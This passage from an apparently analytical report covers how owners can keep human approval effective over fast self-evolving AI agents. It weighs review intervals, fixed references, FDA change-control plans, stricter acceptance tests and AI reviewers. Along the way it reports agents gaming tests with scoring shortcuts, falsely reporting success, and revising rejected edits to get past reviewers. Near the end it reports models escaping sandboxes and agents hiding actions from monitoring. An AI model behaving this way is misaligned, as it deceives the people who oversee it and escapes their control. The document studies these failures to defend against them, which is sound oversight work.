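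OpenAI could only veto a single finalist here, and it had reviewed that finalist before the release. It had made five major updates since the model's launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks (own calculation). Because this was a single release, we can't learn from it how a trait builds up over many generations. A shorter interval between reviews would not have helped, because the reviewers noticed something before the release but the company gave their impression too little weight.

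OpenAI then added evaluations for flattery, which it had not scored before, to its release process, much as fertility was added to the cattle index. It also committed to blocking releases based on expert impressions, even when the figures look good.

### Has anyone varied the interval itself?

None of these agent studies varied how often an owner steps in while keeping the automated test the same. Shao and colleagues measured their agents every ten steps or rounds, and Zhao and colleagues every 20, but neither group acted on the results. Their measurements still allow a guess at what owners would have seen.

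An owner who checked every ten rounds could have noticed at round 60 that the service agent had learned to hand out refunds. With checks every 50 rounds, the owner would have found nothing wrong at round 50 and would not have looked again until round 100. A shop with 5,000 conversations a day gets through the 40 rounds from 60 to 100 in under 12 minutes if all its conversations share one memory (own calculation).

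In Zhao and colleagues' household experiment, the share of harmful requests that the agents carried out rose sharply at first, then levelled off above its starting value. An owner who first reviewed the agents after the rise would have seen little change between reviews, and would have needed to compare them with the original agent to detect the earlier rise. In runs of over 800 steps, safety kept declining.

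Jannink's two schedules for measuring barley come closest to a real test of the interval, but the breeders' test changed whenever they measured, because the model was retrained on the new field data. The gap between measurements was only one or two cycles, compared with 168 generations between the shop manager's Monday checks. The Holstein record covers a similarly small range, from a G of one or less to about two, and US breeders had changed what they scored only six years before generations became shorter.

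## How can an owner keep approval effective when turnover is fast?

An unscored trait falls by d per generation, and at each review the owner recovers some of the loss by choosing among n finalists with accuracy a. To keep her approval effective, she can lower the turnover ratio G, reduce the conflict d between the score and what she wants, judge more accurately, or see more finalists. Each of these takes effort or resources, and the ones that take the least tend to fail in ways that are hard to notice.

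### Reviewing more often

Suppose the manager spends 30 minutes on each of ten finalists, so a review takes five hours. With ten separate lineages at one generation an hour, an accuracy of 0.5 and 40-hour working weeks, reviewing more often has these effects (own calculation):

| Review every | Hours of review per week | Full-time reviewers | Net change per week, d = 0.1 | Net change per week, d = 0.3 |
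|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 5 | 0.1 | −6.8 | −40.4 |
| Day | 35 | 0.9 | +9.6 | −24.0 |
| 6 hours | 140 | 3.5 | +36.0 | +2.4 |
| Hour | 840 | 21 | +112.5 | +78.9 |

Daily review takes nearly all of one person's time and is enough only if the conflict is mild. Hourly review would take 21 people, which makes little sense for a refund procedure.

The table also assumes that accuracy stays at 0.5 however many reviews there are. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each transcript can read 15 in 30 minutes, and a behaviour that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 14% chance of appearing in them (own calculation). Reviewers who fall behind will probably read fewer, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

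Alternatively, the owner can cap the number of generations per approval. If the optimiser has to stop after 24 generations and wait until Monday, the manager still works five hours a week and the trait gains 1.4 instead of losing 6.8, but the optimiser is idle for six days out of seven.

The shop could use that time for better testing. With 800 conversations per variant instead of 50, the lineage would go through about 12 generations a week. A more accurate test increases d, the trait's fall per generation, but d can at most double if the test's accuracy started at 0.5. The trait would then fall by at most 2.5 a week, compared with 16.8 before (own calculation).

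A cap on generations doesn't limit the size of each change, so an optimiser that bundles ten edits into every variant can still change the agent a great deal in 24 generations.

### Finalists from separate lineages

Finalists from separate lineages give the manager a real choice, but running ten lineages at full speed takes ten times the computing power. At the assumed 20 cents per run, the weekly bill rises from $16,800 to $168,000.

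A cheaper option is to divide the existing 100 slots among the lineages. Each lineage then evolves more slowly, which also lowers G (own calculation, with weekly reviews and d = 0.1):

| Separate lineages | Time per generation | G | Hours of review per week | Net change per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 168 | 0.5 | −16.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 hours | 92 | 1 | −6.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 hours | 48 | 2 | −1.2 |
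| 10 | 8.5 hours | 20 | 5 | +1.4 |

For the same computing budget, ten slow lineages protect the trait much better than one fast one. But the shop's score improves more slowly, because its finalist has been through 20 generations of selection instead of 168.

Separate lineages don't help against a habit that the test strongly rewards, because every lineage will acquire it. In Zeng and colleagues' spreadsheet experiment, all eight runs with one small model acquired such a habit. If all ten of the shop's lineages learn to push vouchers, the manager can't choose a finalist that doesn't push them.

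### Keeping a fixed reference

The manager can judge slow changes more accurately by comparing finalists with January's agent as well as with the last approved version, but this leaves G and d unchanged. The extra work is modest, since the shop only has to keep January's agent running and test it on the same conversations as the finalists.

For medical devices that use AI, the US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that manufacturers test each modified device against both the original and the last modified version.

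A reference version helps only with the traits that somebody compares against it. Whoever replaces an outdated reference with a newer version also accepts all the change that has built up since the old one was chosen, so the replacement deserves a more careful review than the routine one.

### Scoring the neglected trait

The owner can also add the trait to the automated test, as US cattle breeders did with fertility. This changes d itself, and it works in every generation, even those that no one reviews.

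Suppose the shop measures how well its agent welcomes questions and adds this measure to the score with weight w. The existing score has a correlation of −r with the trait, and the new measure has a correlation of c with it. If the measure's errors are random, the trait stops falling when

w = r ÷ c

In the earlier example, d = 0.1 corresponded to r = 0.13. Even a mediocre measure with c = 0.5 then needs a weight of only 0.26, which slows progress on the original score by about 3%. For d = 0.3, where r is 0.39, the weight has to be 0.78 and progress slows by about 26%. These figures come from this report's own derivation and calculations, with everything in standard deviations.

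However, errors become systematic once an optimiser selects on them. If the measure counts phrases such as "Do you have any other questions?", variants that use the phrase and then close the chat will score well. If this lowers c from 0.5 to 0.25 while the weight stays at 0.26, the trait falls at half its original rate, even as the measured value rises.

Measures that depend on the agent's own reports are especially weak. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) studied an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software and saves what it learns. When the system accepted the agent's reports of success without checking them against known answers, 12 of 24 tasks produced at least one entry wrongly marked as verified.

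One safeguard is a second measure that is withheld from the optimiser, such as the manager's own ratings of a random sample of conversations. If the automated measure improves and her ratings don't, the lineage is probably gaming the automated measure. Withholding her ratings keeps them informative for longer.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

An owner can also decide in advance which changes are acceptable and let the optimiser make them without asking. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal version of this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a *predetermined change control plan*, it can request authorisation for specific future changes when it requests authorisation for the device.

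According to the FDA, a plan should have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. It specifies how often they will happen, whether software makes them automatically, and whether they apply to every device or only to some.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the criteria for passing the tests in advance.
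- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they add up to.

The manufacturer can then make a listed change without another submission, provided it follows the protocol. If the modified device fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, the change doesn't go ahead. A significant change outside the plan, or a listed change that departs from the protocol, is likely to need new authorisation. Changes to the plan itself generally need it too, so a manufacturer generally can't loosen its test criteria on its own. The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is, and selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal.

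*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises examples from the August 2025 version. Under its plan, a manufacturer could retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but not add a new kind of prediction. It could also make software that assesses skin lesions available on other smartphones with good enough cameras, but not offer it directly to patients.

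These plans are still uncommon. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The manufacturer had to show that the update met the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, and that it was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. The fixed targets serve the same purpose as January's agent, since "no worse" usually allows a small loss, and small losses can add up over several updates.

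#### A plan for the shop

The shop's plan might let the optimiser reword the refund procedure and add notes about couriers, but not change who qualifies for a refund, add tools or edit the test. Each new version would have to pass the test on conversations the optimiser has never seen, and could offer vouchers in no more than 3% of conversations where the shop owes a refund. Within those limits, the optimiser could release a new version every hour.

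This uses the owner's most far-reaching power, setting the test, to limit how far certain traits can change. It doesn't lower G or give the manager more finalists.

The main drawback is that the owner has to predict the changes. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. This suits a company that expects to retrain a model a few times, but an optimiser's edits are open-ended, so nobody can list them beforehand. The FDA will consider automatic updates, though it acknowledges that they add complexity and suggests setting boundaries for them.

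A plan that only specifies which files the optimiser may edit is also too loose. It permits rewording the refund procedure, yet new wording can discourage questions. The FDA's guidance partly deals with this by requiring tests of features that a change isn't meant to affect but might. For the shop, that means setting limits on behaviour, which it can do only for traits someone has thought of. The manager still has to read conversations to find what the plan has missed.

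### Stricter tests for each change

ZayxShawn's acceptance rule, PACE, works like a series of bets on the test cases where either the variant or its parent succeeds, but not both. The stake starts at 1, grows by 50% each time the variant succeeds, and shrinks by 50% each time the parent does. The program accepts the variant if the stake reaches 20.

If the variant is no better than its parent, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The program can therefore check after every case and stop as soon as the result is clear. Eight wins in a row are enough, but with one loss it takes ten wins (own calculation).

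In one of ZayxShawn's experiments, the optimiser could make one large improvement by removing a harmful instruction. The usual rule of keeping any change that raised the score accepted about three changes per run, and 30–42% of them brought no improvement. PACE accepted only the large improvement and needed about 18% fewer test cases. With the larger of two models, accuracy rose by an average of 74 points under PACE and 54 under the usual rule. Each average comes from five runs, and the usual rule's results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of cases did as well as PACE.

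PACE can miss part of a smaller gain. When the harmful instruction was milder, removing it was worth about 18 points. The usual rule gained all 18, while PACE gained 14.

This strictness would make PACE reject most small improvements to the shop's agent, while a voucher habit could still pass. The stake tends to grow only if the variant wins at least 63% of the cases where the two agents differ. A voucher habit that raises the score from 80% to 90% wins about 69% of them, so PACE would accept it after about 170 conversations on average. A clearer explanation that raises the score by one point wins about 52% and would almost always fail (own calculation, treating the two agents' results as independent). PACE therefore greatly reduces random changes and their side effects, but it does not block a trait that really raises the score.

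#### Checking skills before the agent uses them

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, examine agents that write new skills after each round of tasks. The agent has its existing skills in view when it writes new ones, so a mistake in one skill can end up in later ones. Shang and colleagues therefore test each skill before the agent can use it:

1. A program checks that the skill has the right format.
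2. The agent attempts 14 separate tasks with and without the skill, which must not lower its success rate.
3. A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice.
4. The skills that pass are tried together, and each joins the final set only if it improves the joint result.

They compared this with accepting every skill, over five rounds of 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. The agent started with three hand-written skills and a success rate of 46%.

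| Round | Success, all skills accepted | Skills | Success, skills tested first | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table because the agent wrote its skills while working on these same 50 tasks. On 25 unused tasks, the tested skills raised success from 32% to 44%, or three more tasks, but Shang and colleagues compared them there only with the starting agent. On 200 simpler tasks from another benchmark, the success rate was 57.5% for the starting agent, 65.5% with the full collection and 69.0% with the tested skills.

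The last step also resembles the rule that ZayxShawn criticises, because it keeps a skill if the score goes up on the same 14 tasks. Averaging three attempts reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

Testing skills this way also takes a lot of computation. Shang and colleagues count the second check as needing no calls to a language model, but the agent that attempts the tasks runs on one. Trying each of about 35 new skills once on each of 14 tasks takes about 490 runs per round (own calculation), roughly as many as the shop uses for a whole generation.

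Shang and colleagues also tried to repair the agent that had accepted everything, whose success had dropped 12.3 points from its peak. Removing the eight skills they identified as harmful recovered 1.7 points, and removing those skills and all their descendants recovered 6.7. They conclude that the damage is irreversible.

That claim is too strong for an owner who keeps old versions. An owner who had saved the 105 skills from round 3 could restore them and recover all 12.3 points, but would lose every good skill written since. The result is therefore a good reason to save complete versions, but an owner who finds a fault late still may not be able to remove it and keep the rest.

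### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read all 35,000 of the shop's conversations in a week, which would take a person more than half a year of full-time work. It doesn't have to be very accurate to help. Suppose the agent pressures customers in 0.1% of conversations, and the AI reviewer flags half of those cases along with 1% of harmless conversations. It then flags about 370 conversations, including 17 or 18 of the real cases. If the manager reads 50 of the flagged conversations, she has about a 91% chance of seeing at least one real case, compared with 5% if she reads 50 conversations at random (own calculation).

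But this works only if the AI reviewer recognises the behaviour. If it mistakes polite pressure for good service, it won't flag those cases, and a manager who reads only flagged conversations will never see them. She should keep reading some conversations at random.

The AI reviewer, the automated test and the agent are quite likely to share blind spots if they all run on similar models. Suppose the test and the reviewer each miss 40% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 16% of faults get past both, but if they make the same mistakes, 40% do. Selection makes this worse, because the variants that survive the test are disproportionately those whose faults it misses.

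*HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a separate AI reviewer that rejects the optimiser's edits if they copy test questions and their answers into the harness or add too many worked examples. This separation prevents the optimiser from approving its own work, but the two may still make the same mistakes. Whether they do depends more on which models they use and what each gets to see.

In HarnessEvolve, the optimiser can also revise a rejected edit a fixed number of times. Revision may fix the fault or only make it harder to spot. If the reviewer misses a fault 20% of the time and the optimiser gets three attempts, a faulty edit has a 49% chance of getting through. This is my own example, and it assumes the reviewer's mistakes are independent.

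The shop can reduce these risks by using a reviewer from a different model family and giving it different evidence. For example, order records show which customers accepted a voucher when the shop owed them a refund, even if the conversation sounded friendly. The manager can also test the reviewer by mixing in conversations with known faults and counting how many it flags. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the language model's review lowered final success by 4 points, while leaving out the trial runs lowered it by 10. With 50 tasks the difference is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that having an AI read a change can't replace trying it out.

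### What does waiting cost?

Kulveit and colleagues object that companies that wait for human approval may lose to companies that don't, and this applies to nearly all of these measures. The disadvantage is easy to exaggerate, because the optimiser can keep working while the manager reads, and only the release has to wait.

Suppose the shop's agent handles one percentage point more of its conversations correctly with each week of evolution. With weekly approval, the version in service is on average half a week behind, so it gives 25 fewer good answers a day, or 175 a week. A fault that affects 1% of conversations and goes unnoticed for 14 days harms 700 customers. If a bad voucher and a missed good answer are equally serious, weekly approval prevents as much harm as it causes if it stops one such fault every four weeks (own example).

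A competitor's lead may also be smaller than its scores suggest, if it comes from scoring shortcuts like those Zeng and colleagues found. But the objection is strongest for the traits that most need an owner's attention. If customers can see faster service but can't see that an agent discourages questions, a careful shop is at a disadvantage while it waits and may later get little credit for waiting.

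In 2026, leading AI companies showed that they could pause work, at least briefly. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Anthropic wrote in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

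OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is less than a third of the roughly five and a half weeks between finished models at Anthropic. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October.

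So stopping can be practical and can reveal faults that a company missed while running at full speed. But these pauses followed security incidents, and none was a scheduled review of which traits had built up. A company may tolerate 11 idle days once, but not every month. The August pause didn't prevent the September incident, which suggests that how an owner uses a pause matters more than how long it lasts.

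Another proposal is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, which Anthropic committed to in September and OpenAI promised to match. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in an earlier pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
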